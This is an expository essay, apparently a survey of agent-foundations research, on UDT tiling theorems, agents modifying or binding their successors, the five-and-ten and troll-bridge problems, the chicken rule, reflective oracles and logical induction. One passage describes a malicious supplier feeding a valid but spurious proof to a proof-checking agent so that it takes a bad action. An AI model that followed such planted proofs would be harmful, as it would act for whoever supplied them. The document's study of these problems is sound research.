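UDT 1.1 ranks policies by this quantity. Therefore, for every policy that modifies the agent, there is another that is just as good and leaves it unchanged, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem does not rule out the agent modifying itself when the two policies tie. The proof also works for any prior, even an absurd one, so it does not show that the theory the agent keeps will serve it well.

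Policy fairness would fail if an inspector read the agent's program on Tuesday and fined it $50 for working out its actions by UDT, but did not fine an agent that read the same actions from a fixed list. A UDT agent that heard about the inspector on Monday would rewrite itself to read from such a list, because this would save $50 without changing its outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues think any tiling theorem must exclude cases like this, since an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying as they are. They consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish it for having a program in C++ instead of Python.

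The assumption can also fail in less artificial cases. A trading partner might be able to check a ten-line program but not a long calculation, and offer better terms to an agent that ran the short program. A UDT agent would then have a good reason to simplify itself, even if it intended to act exactly as before.

### Trust without prediction

Demski and colleagues find Theorem 1 unsatisfying because a UDT 1.1 agent settles all its choices in a single calculation, so no earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one. They want a theorem that satisfies Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean Principle, which says that an agent should be able to trust its later self by reasoning about what sort of decision-maker it will be, without predicting what it will do. An agent that could already predict all its later choices would have no thinking left to do when it made them.

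Earlier research ran into the same difficulty. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, researchers at MIRI found a way for Bayesian agents to form hypotheses about agents like themselves, using hypothetical devices called reflective oracles. But these devices can determine the output of any computation in advance, including their own, so this approach doesn't explain how an agent could trust a choice it cannot foresee.

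UDT 1.0 is a better candidate for such an explanation because it chooses one action at a time and may be uncertain about its other choices. For the same reason, it can fail to tile. In the game with red and green buttons, an agent that expects itself to press red does so both times and gets $5 instead of $10. If in the first round it can also press green and force itself to press green in the second, it takes that option because it is worth $10. It thereby modifies itself, in effect moving towards UDT 1.1.

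Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming "policy coordination". Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then the action it prescribes on every observation must seem at least as good as the agent's actual action. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green seems worse in each round.

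The proof from policy fairness and policy coordination is short. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action on some observation. By policy fairness, its effective policy is exactly as good as its actual one. By policy coordination, the action that the effective policy prescribes on that observation must then seem at least as good as the self-modifying action. But the prescribed action is not self-modifying, which contradicts the supposition.

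However, policy coordination comes close to assuming the conclusion. An agent has reason to bind its later self when it expects that self to choose badly, and policy coordination assumes that it doesn't expect this. Demski and colleagues write that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. The proof doesn't depend on the agent reasoning about how it will make those decisions.

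### The third theorem

Theorem 3 also concerns UDT 1.0, but it replaces policy coordination with assumptions about what the agent believes about its own decision procedure. The paper's formalism has no explicit notion of time, but it is easiest to picture an agent choosing an action now and another later. There are five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: a self-modifying action forces exactly one other action, which is not itself a self-modification.
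- Fine-grained fairness: modifying oneself now is worth exactly as much as performing the outward double now and taking the forced action later by choice.
- Faith in the joint maximum: consider the best pair of actions, one now and one later. If the agent learns only that its later action will be the one from that pair, whatever it is, it must expect to do at least as well as the pair itself would do.
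- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later action UDT 1.0 ranks highest is also the later action in the best pair.
- Knowledge of one's own procedure: the agent is certain that its later action will be whichever one UDT 1.0 ranks highest.

The proof starts from any self-modifying action and compares a series of expected utilities, all calculated using the prior. "Ordinary" actions are those that do not modify the agent.

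| What the agent does | Compared with the line above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Modifies itself now | | |
| Performs the double now and the forced action later | Equal | Fine-grained fairness |
| Takes the best ordinary action now and the forced action later | At least as good | The double is an ordinary action |
| Takes the best pair of actions | At least as good | The forced action is one of the possible later actions |
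| Takes the best ordinary action now and, later, whichever action belongs to the best pair | At least as good | Faith in the joint maximum |
| Takes the best ordinary action now and, later, whichever action UDT 1.0 ranks highest | Equal | Action coordination |
| Takes the best ordinary action now | Equal | Knowledge of one's own procedure |

The last line is at least as good as the first, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

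From the fifth line on, the agent knows its later action only by a description and no longer needs to know which action it is. Similarly, someone watching a chess program knows that the program will play the move it rates highest without knowing which move that is. The agent has to infer from this description that its later self needs no correction. Of the three theorems, only this one meets the Vingean Principle.

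### How much do the assumptions exclude?

The inspector also violates fine-grained fairness if he fines the agent for any action it works out on the day. The agent then does $50 better by forcing Tuesday's sale on Monday than by deciding on Tuesday to sell. An agent could also have good reason to fix Tuesday's action on Monday if it thinks someone may tamper with its program overnight, but an agent that knows its own procedure doesn't have this worry.

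Limited self-modification excludes actions that force several choices at once, even when the agent would benefit from them. Suppose the button game has three rounds, and the agent wins $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds and nothing otherwise. In each round, it is sure its other presses will be red. Changing one or two presses to green would lose it the $5, so red seems right in each round, whether the agent considers that choice alone or together with any one other. But an action that pressed green now and forced green in both other rounds would be worth $10, so the agent would take it if it could. Demski and colleagues expect that the assumption could be relaxed considerably, but the example suggests that this would require a stronger assumption about coordination.

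Action coordination rules out the two-round game if the agent gives its other press a 20% chance of being green, because UDT 1.0 then ranks red highest although the best pair is two greens. If the chance is 50%, action coordination allows the game, because pressing green is then worth $5 and pressing red $2.50, so UDT 1.0 ranks green highest in each round. The agent would still gain by forcing its second press to be green, since this raises the value of the first from $5 to $10. Faith in the joint maximum and knowledge of one's own procedure remove this incentive, but only because together they require the agent to be certain that it will press green again, which means it can predict its later choice in a game this simple.

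An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix to the paper, assumes a stricter form of coordination, in which learning one of the agent's actions never changes which action is best elsewhere. This assumption would exclude the button game whatever the agent expected of itself, because red is the best reply to red and green is the best reply to green.

Demski and colleagues are uneasy about assuming faith in the joint maximum. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Suppose the agent's own probabilities imply that the best pair of moves would give it a 70% chance of winning, but it hasn't yet worked out which moves these are. The assumption requires it to expect at least a 70% chance already. An agent that expected only 60% from its unknown second move might prefer to bind itself to a particular one. They admit that the assumption almost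 violates the Vingean Principle, because the agent need not foresee its choice but must judge its value as well as if it did.

An approximate form of the assumption may be enough. An anonymous note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, points out that the proof uses the assumption only once. If the agent undervalues its unknown later action by at most ε, it can prefer a self-modifying action by at most ε. In the chess example, binding itself could seem better by at most ten percentage points. The note also argues that this undervaluation averages out to zero for an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from them. This requires further assumptions about the environment or a commitment to keep trying every option.

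The paper raises two other concerns. First, an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because at any given time it has seen only some of the consequences. The paper therefore suggests that even the most realistic tiling theorems will probably keep some limit on self-modification. Second, the proof requires the agent to have probabilities about its own probabilities. The reflection principle of Christiano and his colleagues could prevent this from producing contradictions, but nobody could compute the resulting probabilities. How UDT should handle an agent's uncertainty about its own calculations remains an open problem.

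Demski has since written a sequel, *Communication & Trust*, which he describes in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) as an incremental improvement. The sequel drops the special class of self-modifying actions and allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. In his working notes, Demski (2025) traces the idea to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion to improve the theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. In a research statement for MATS, a mentoring programme, Demski says he now gives the search for a perfect decision theory lower priority than the question of when agents that update should trust each other.

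### A case in which UDT might replace itself

The main published doubt about UDT's stability comes from an argument about EDT. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks what sort of successor an EDT agent would choose if nobody could observe or predict its choices.

In his example, Alice and Bob each appoint a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can appoint a simple program that never pays, or an updateless agent that maximises expected utility under her prior. Bob has the same options, and Alice thinks he is equally likely to choose either. She is almost certain that two updateless successors would make the same decision, but she doesn't regard her choice of successor as evidence about anything on Bob's side.

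If Alice appoints the updateless agent, it will pay. It reasons that if it pays, an updateless successor on Bob's side almost certainly pays too, so paying is worth about 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, while refusing is worth about nothing. But Alice expects an average of $5 from Bob's side whichever successor she appoints, so she appoints the program that never pays, which saves her $1.

Finnveden concludes that Son-of-EDT is not an updateless version of EDT. He suspects that, in general, an EDT agent wants its successor to help those whose decisions were correlated with the agent's own, and has no interest in the successor's new correlations. The result depends on the two successors being unable to see what kind of agent they are facing. If they could, appointing the updateless one would be much better.

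One sceptic about UDT's stability has applied the same reasoning to UDT itself. An agent that uses UDT now and expects to use it later is in Alice's position if its later decision is correlated with Bob's but its present decision isn't. Leaving its later self free is worth $4, and binding it to refuse is worth $5. So the agent modifies itself, even though it was already updateless and nobody punished it for being updateless.

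This does not contradict the theorems, because they assume fine-grained fairness, which fails here. Fine-grained fairness requires that binding oneself to refuse be worth the same as refusing later by choice. Here binding is worth $5, but refusing later is worth nothing, since it is strong evidence that an updateless successor on Bob's side refuses too. The assumption therefore excludes both perverse inspectors and ordinary cases in which an agent's later deliberation is evidence about how others deliberate but its earlier decision to bind itself is not.

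A defender of UDT replied that a tiling result always depends on assumptions, so it is more useful to ask when UDT tiles. On this view, binding oneself and deciding later are two ways of reaching the same action, and a fair environment should treat them alike. The sceptic agreed that this assumption would remove the counterexample but doubted that it usually holds, because a person choosing what to program into a machine probably decides like other people, while the machine, making the same choice a thousand years later with far more computing power, probably decides like other machines.

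The defence works for cases like Newcomb's problem, where a predictor responds to what the agent will do, regardless of how it decides. It is weaker for cooperation between strangers who reason alike, because their method of reasoning is the only link between them. UDT's stability in those cases depends on whether an agent's correlations with others stay the same as it learns and grows. The defender hoped that a more general form of UDT might tile under weaker assumptions, but nobody has produced one.

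### Staying and arriving

Even a theorem with much weaker assumptions would describe only agents that already use UDT, which judge possible modifications by UDT's formula with their own priors. An agent that starts with another theory uses a different formula, so the theorems don't limit what it will choose.

Self-modification does lead one agent to the right decision theory. The UDT 1.0 agent with two buttons can see, by its own standard, that it should force itself to press green, and so it begins to act like a UDT 1.1 agent. It can do this because it already ranks options by its prior and by what would follow from its own policy. The CDT agent that rewrote itself at 7am did not rank options this way. If Arbital is right that all of that agent's descendants inherit the same cutoff, Son-of-CDT is also stable, and the agent ends up with a rule that still two-boxes against the 6am predictor.

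## How can reasoning about one's own choice go wrong?

CDT, EDT and UDT all require an agent to compare the consequences of each of its options, including those it will turn down. This is awkward for an agent that knows its own program, because it may be able to prove which option it will take, and must then work out what would happen if it took an option that it provably doesn't take. Some very simple agents get this wrong however long they think.

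### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program, and its surroundings are another program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent has the full text of both. It searches for proofs in PA of statements of the form

if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y

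where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect the search to fail, because the $10 bill really is worth more. But if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

In formal logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So whenever A is false, the statement is true, and logicians call it vacuously true. For an agent that takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get 0" and "if I take the $10, I get a million" are therefore both true.

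Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0". The agent can reason about its own program as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. Then my search will find a proof in which the $5 comes out ahead, so I will take the $5.
3. I will then get 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. I will not take the $10, so the second half of S is vacuously true.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.

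By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S. The agent finds this proof of S and takes the $5, which makes S true. It rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, but that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. The agent has made no logical error and formed no false belief. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof "spurious".

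The program treats the two options unequally, since it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A more even-handed agent could search from the shortest proof upwards and accept the first one it finds about the payoffs. In this simple case it would take the $10, because the correct payoffs are easy to prove. But if its surroundings are harder to analyse, a spurious proof may be shorter than the genuine one because it can skip that analysis. Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order* that the Löbian argument requires the agent to know enough about its own search order to infer, from the existence of a spurious proof, that it will find that proof before a genuine one.

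A spurious proof could also come from someone else. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof, checks it, and takes the recommended action if the proof is valid. A malicious supplier can give this agent a spurious proof, which will pass the check because it is valid. The same could happen to an agent with an untrusted "suggester" and a reliable "verifier", if the verifier checks only conditionals of this kind.

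An agent could avoid the problem by asking how some other program, such as one that always takes the $10, would do in its place. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this gives the right answers when payoffs depend only on the action. But the agent would have to know in advance which parts of the world are copies of itself, so it could replace those too. UDT is interesting partly because an agent that reasons about its own output might discover its copies by deduction.

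### Taking any action one can rule out

Vladimir Nesov found a fix. Before the agent looks for proofs about payoffs, it checks each action for a proof that it will not take that action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. This rule is known as "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose the five-and-ten agent uses the rule and checks the $10 first. If S had a proof, PA would prove that taking the $10 yields 0. PA also proves, from the text of the surroundings, that taking the $10 yields 10, so it would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would find this proof and take the $10, making S false. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails, and Löb's theorem cannot be applied.

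The rule works in general because PA is sound. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof for any action, and the agent never has to apply the rule. If the agent could prove two different payoffs for an action, it could also prove that it won't take that action. It can therefore prove at most one payoff for each action, and that payoff is the real one. In an unsound system the rule could be disastrous, because a mistaken proof that the agent will not walk off a cliff would make it do so.

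An agent can get the same protection from the order of its search. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a "proof-based UDT" that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. It takes the first action that PA proves will lead to the outcome it is considering. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a false assumption. The agent would then take either that action, which is impossible if PA is sound, or another one that really does lead to the best outcome.

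In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, this agent first checks whether either action provably earns the 3 points for exploiting the other player. Neither does, since the copy always acts as the agent does. The agent then finds a proof that cooperating earns 2 points, and cooperates. It doesn't need to be told that the other player is a copy. However, the method is unreliable when the agent uses it to judge a different program. Suppose the options High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and a program always picks Low. PA proves that this program never picks Medium, and hence that if it picked Medium it would get 3. A search that checks Medium before High would return Medium as the program's best option.

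Benson-Tilsen proves that, for simple agents of this type, starting with the best possible outcome is the only search order that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs. He is not entirely happy with this result, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also leaves open whether a UDT agent would delete the chicken rule from its program if it could. If it would, this version of UDT would not be reflectively stable.

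### What modal UDT can achieve

Researchers have proved exact results about modal UDT, a version of proof-based UDT in which the agent's action depends only on which statements about its situation are provable. The name comes from modal logic, which treats provability (□) as an operator.

A problem is provably fair if PA can prove that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor predicts the agent's action by running its program. The main result is that for every provably fair problem, there is a finite set of true axioms such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get when it searches for proofs in PA plus those axioms.

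A fair problem assigns one outcome to each action, so the extra axioms in the proof can state which outcome each action leads to. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best achievable outcome. It can't prove that any action leads to a better one, because it would then take that action and, since the axioms are true, get an outcome that no agent can get. These axioms about the particular problem aren't needed, however, because a sufficiently strong statement about the consistency of PA is enough. How strong it must be depends on the problem.

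The theorem does not provide one agent that succeeds everywhere. For any decision theory T, there is a fair problem that pays $1 for the action T would take in it and $2 for any other action. T gets $1, while an agent that blindly takes another action gets $2. A version of UDT with stronger axioms can work out what the weaker version does and choose differently, but the stronger version has its own problem of the same kind.

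The guarantee also fails when the environment responds to what PA can prove about the agent. Suppose one problem gives a prize if PA proves that the agent raises its left hand, and another gives a prize if PA proves that it raises its right. An agent that always raises the same hand wins one of the prizes, but no modal agent wins both. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so a modal agent would find the same statements provable in both problems and raise the same hand in each. PA can prove this. If the agent won both prizes, PA would also prove that the agent raises different hands in the two problems, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

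### Unlikely actions and exploration

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. To evaluate an action A, an EDT agent needs the probability of each outcome B given A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it will not take A, the fraction is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An ideal Bayesian agent is certain of every logical truth, so if it knows its program and inputs, it is certain which action it will take.

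Adding some uncertainty makes the fraction defined but not necessarily sensible. Suppose the left road is worth 5 and the right road 10. An agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The damage would lower the value it gets by 20. Given that it goes right, it expects 10 − 20 = −10, so it goes left. Demski and Garrabrant use a story like this to show how a bad choice can support itself, since going right is a sign of damage only because the agent avoids it when healthy. In a similar example, Soares and Fallenstein note that if the agent did take the better action, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

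An agent could instead learn what its actions lead to by occasionally trying each one at random. This works in many cases, but only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat the results of exploring as irrelevant to its ordinary choices.

An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploration when others predict its behavior. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the applicant would steal only on a rare random impulse, the interviewer may be unable to foresee the theft, so the applicant gets the job and keeps what they steal. An applicant who steals as a matter of policy doesn't get the job. Random trials show what happens when an agent steals unpredictably, but the agent needs to know what would happen if it deliberately chose to steal.

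### The troll bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem where the usual protections against spurious proofs do not help. An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or stay where it is, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, and stays where it is if it finds no proofs.

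Let C be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". The agent reasons in PA:

1. Suppose C has a proof, and suppose that I cross.
2. I can prove that staying is worth 0, so I would not cross unless I had also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, and hence that I do not cross.
4. But I do cross, and PA can verify what a program does, so PA also proves that I cross. PA is inconsistent.
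5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
6. So if C has a proof, C is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves C, so the agent concludes that crossing would get it blown up and stays where it is. But PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so a program that crossed without reasoning about it would get 10.

This first problem is provably fair, so modal UDT can solve it with the right axioms. If the agent may assume that PA is consistent, it proves that crossing is worth 10 and crosses. But if the troll's behavior depends on the consistency of the agent's new, stronger system, the same argument again keeps the agent from crossing.

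An agent that relies on proofs alone understandably refuses to cross, because it can't prove its own logic is consistent and so can't prove the bridge is safe. One might expect an agent that uses probabilities to treat the troll as a small risk. If it assigned a 1% chance to an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

In the probabilistic version, the agent doesn't cross either. It is certain of everything PA proves and has its own chicken rule, by which it crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose C is provable and the agent crosses. The agent is certain of C, so it can't have crossed for the expected utility. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge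 blows up. As before, C is true if it is provable, so it is provable, and the agent is certain that crossing leads to −10. Even if the explosion cost it only a millionth of a dollar, the same argument would make the agent give up 10 to avoid that loss, however confident it was in its own logic.

Experience may not help the agent. Suppose it learns over many rounds and sometimes crosses at random, and the troll also punishes random crossings. A logical inductor, which learns to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. A learner that doesn't reason logically can do better, as long as it starts with a high enough expectation of crossing.

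### Is it a mistake not to cross?

One commenter on Demski's essay thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was sound. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the agent should not cross.

Demski replied with an example from chess. A player could force checkmate in four moves by putting their queen in danger. They reason that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so they conclude that they would bungle it if they made the move. The commenter pointed out that players who aren't sure of their skill may be right to distrust a brilliant-looking move. Demski conceded this, but maintained that it makes no sense to reject a move for fear of later mistakes when the only reason to expect them is that the move looks bad. He was less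 sure that the proof-based agent makes this error, and based his argument on the probabilistic agent.

Another commenter proposed a distinction that I find helpful for placing the disagreement.

An observer who knows the agent's program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, since only a faulty agent of that design would cross. But this inference assumes that a healthy agent would refuse, and the agent is still deciding whether to cross. On this view, the agent is using an observer's prediction when it needs to estimate what crossing would cause.

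One can fairly object that in the probabilistic version the troll punishes the agent for its reason for crossing. That makes the problem unfair in the usual sense, so failing it need not count against a decision theory. This objection is a better excuse for the lost 10 than for the agent's certainty. An agent that is unsure whether its logic is consistent should be unsure whether the bridge will explode, but this agent is sure whatever its prior, which looks like a mistake even if no troll ever exists.

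It is also hard to say what the agent should do differently. Without the chicken rule, it would be vulnerable to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Scott Garrabrant had suggested using the lengths of proofs to help distinguish genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this with a problem much like the troll bridge. In this problem, the risky action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the safe action yields 5.

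In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests that an agent should have both conditional expectations (what it would expect on learning that it had crossed) and counterfactual expectations (what it thinks would happen if it crossed). He claims that a bookmaker could exploit any agent whose two expectations differ, so they should agree in real situations. But the agent need not calculate one from the other, so they could differ in a hypothetical situation. If C has a proof, as step 1 of the argument supposes, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing is −10, but its counterfactual expectation could still be 10. The agent could then cross because of its counterfactual expectation. The troll does not punish crossing for that reason, so the argument for C fails. Without a proof of C, the two expectations need not differ. Demski admits that he has not yet constructed a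 theory that works this way.

### Can an agent predict its own choice?

All these problems involve an agent that can draw conclusions about its own action before it acts, but this ability has a limit. Suppose an agent has a procedure that always predicts its next action correctly, and it can run the procedure before acting. It could then go right if the procedure predicts left, and left if it predicts right. Either prediction would be wrong, so no such procedure exists for an agent that follows this rule. This is a diagonal argument, like the one behind Gödel's sentence, and the chicken rule applies the same method to predictions proved in PA.

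Despite this argument, an outsider with more computing power can predict the agent, as long as it doesn't reveal the prediction to the agent. Demski and Garrabrant note that a predictor that does announce its predictions may gain some control over an agent that tends to do as predicted, since it can choose which of several self-fulfilling predictions to announce. The agent can defend itself by choosing a policy in advance that specifies how it will respond to each announcement.

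Isaac Levi drew the stronger conclusion that "deliberation crowds out prediction", so people can't assign probabilities to their own options while choosing among them. Wolfgang Spohn similarly argued that a decision theory should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is deciding between. One argument for this view is that if someone offers me good odds that I will take the $10, I can accept the bet and then take the $10 to win it. The odds I would accept therefore show what I am willing to do, not how likely I thought I was to do it.

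Alan Hájek, who rejects the thesis, replies that the bet interferes with the belief it is supposed to measure, so the belief may exist even if the bet fails to measure it. A woman who has ordered coffee every morning for twenty years can be nearly certain that she will order it today, even as she reads the menu. The reply seems right about people, and more clearly right about a program that has access to its own source code and can prove theorems about it. Such a program will draw conclusions about its own action unless its design prevents this. Even if it followed Spohn and assigned no probabilities to its acts, it would still need to know what each act would lead to.

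Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices from MIRI's research, let agents predict themselves and each other without contradiction. An agent can ask such an oracle whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

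A program might ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But the oracle can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and either answer is allowed. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also supplied the probabilities for Christiano's reflection principle, guarantees that some way of answering works for all programs at once. Similarly, two players of rock-paper-scissors who each consult the oracle about the other can settle on playing each move a third of the time.

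Such agents can have accurate beliefs about how likely they are to take each action, but the oracle does not specify how to evaluate the actions they don't take. In the standard construction, the agent's model of the world is a program with a slot for its action, and the agent compares the results of putting different actions into the slot. This is essentially CDT, so the agent defects against its copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

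### What logic leaves open

People discussing the five-and-ten problem find it obvious that taking the $10 would yield 10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because we look at the problem from outside. We describe the surroundings first and then imagine different agents in them, which already separates the agent from the rest of the world. The agent is part of that world and can't observe what would happen if its program gave a different output. People somehow manage to take the $10 anyway. Someone certain to take it might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but this odd thought is harmless because it still gives them a reason to take the $10.

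These agents lack a theory of logical counterfactuals. Ordinary logic can't supply one, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In *Two Attempts*, Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If someone proved it false, it would still seem right to say that if it were true, much of the internet's cryptography would fail, and wrong to say that the moon would be made of cheese. In formal logic, both conditionals would be true.

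Soares and Fallenstein also consider a diagram like those used for CDT, with arrows for logical as well as causal connections. The agent would change the output of its own algorithm and trace the effects. To draw the diagram, it would have to recognise its algorithm wherever it appears, even if it is disguised or written in another programming language. It would also need a rule for how a change in one algorithm affects others that resemble it but never refer to it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no such rule and think there may be no satisfactory general method. Eisenstat has suggested treating counterfactuals more like probabilities, as subjective judgements that only have to satisfy certain consistency conditions. The weakest condition Demski discusses is that an agent must be right about the results of the actions it actually takes, which leaves its beliefs about other actions almost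 unconstrained.

An agent that tries to derive its own decision theory therefore needs some way of judging the actions it won't take, in addition to its logic, its prior and its goals. Two agents with the same logic, prior and goals could choose differently, one taking the $5 and the other the $10, without either having proved anything false. The agent that takes the $5 would not discover its mistake by searching for more proofs, since a long enough search led it to that choice. It would not learn from the result either, because it would receive the $5 it expected and never find out what taking the $10 would have brought.

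## How can an agent hold reasonable beliefs about mathematics it has not worked out?

An agent that judges its options by searching for proofs will often have to act before it finds one. It may know its own program and every program around it but not what they will do, because it hasn't had time to run them. It then needs degrees of belief about the results of calculations it hasn't finished. Dai's account of UDT took these beliefs as given, under the name "mathematical intuition".

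*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. The output might depend on a coin toss we did not see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which we haven't worked out. We can settle the digit by thinking, but we have to look at the coin to settle the toss. The paper makes the same comparison between a ten-sided die and the tenth digit of √10. After a minute's thought, someone might give each a 10% chance of being 7. After a day's work they might lower the chance for the digit to 1%, and with unlimited time they would lower it to zero, while the chance for the die would stay at 10%.

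### Logical omniscience

Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the 87,653rd digit of π. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Let S be the statement that the digit is a 7. If S is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anything implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A Bayesian must then be as sure of S as of 1 + 1 = 2. If S is false, it implies a contradiction and must have probability zero. Either way, the agent must be certain about the digit without having calculated it. This property is called logical omniscience, and the statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

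Such an agent could not derive a decision theory step by step, because it would know from the start what every policy was worth under its prior, which successor it would install, and what its own program would output. A real agent must calculate the expected utilities in the formulas for CDT, EDT and UDT. It may know exactly how a policy's payoff depends on a digit of π and still not know what the policy is worth if it has not calculated that digit.

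Demski and Garrabrant explain why the theory can't be repaired by starting with a prior that a computer can calculate and updating it on each theorem the agent proves. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent formal system of the usual kind can settle every arithmetical statement, so no computable assignment of probabilities fits all the consequences of a theory as rich as arithmetic. Every hypothesis in the agent's prior is therefore wrong somewhere, and the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever as proofs arrive. A well-chosen prior can prevent this in a restricted domain, but no one has a general recipe for choosing it.

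### A bookmaker who has done the calculation

The usual Dutch book test does not help either. Suppose an agent will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket worth $1 if S is true. A bookmaker who calculates the digit can buy the ticket if the digit is a 7, making 90 cents, and otherwise sell the ticket and keep the 10 cents. He is certain to win, although the agent's only fault is having calculated less than he has. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that only a logically omniscient agent could pass this test, and called for a weaker one.

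Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker test. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market that opens once a day. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a statement a probability of 10% one day, anyone can buy or sell its shares for 10 cents that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually publishes more theorems.

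A trader is a program that takes the day's number, n, and all the prices so far as input, and places orders. It must compute its strategy in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Computer scientists call such programs efficient.

Because many statements can be neither proved nor refuted, the market values a trader's shares in every "plausible world", meaning every way of labelling statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Suppose the theorem prover publishes "A or B" but can never prove either A or B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. In every plausible world, those shares are worth at least $10. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out, shares that paid out only on a proof would measure whether a statement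 was provable. The prices of A and "not A" then wouldn't need to add up to $1.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploit the market. An agent whose probabilities satisfy this criterion is called a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The theorem prover publishes the statement on day 4. At worst, the trader is down $1.50 after three days. On day 4 it is certain to be up $2, and from then on it gains another 50 cents every day. The criterion forbids this, so the price can't stay at 50 cents. But the criterion allows a bookmaker to win 90 cents by calculating one digit of π. An agent can satisfy it and still lose many bets to people who have thought for longer.

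### Setting the prices

The main result of *Logical Induction* is that a computer can calculate prices that meet the criterion. Each day, the algorithm adds one more trader to its pool from a list of all efficient traders. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could take the trader over it in some plausible world. It then adds the orders together into those of one combined trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. Finally, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true.

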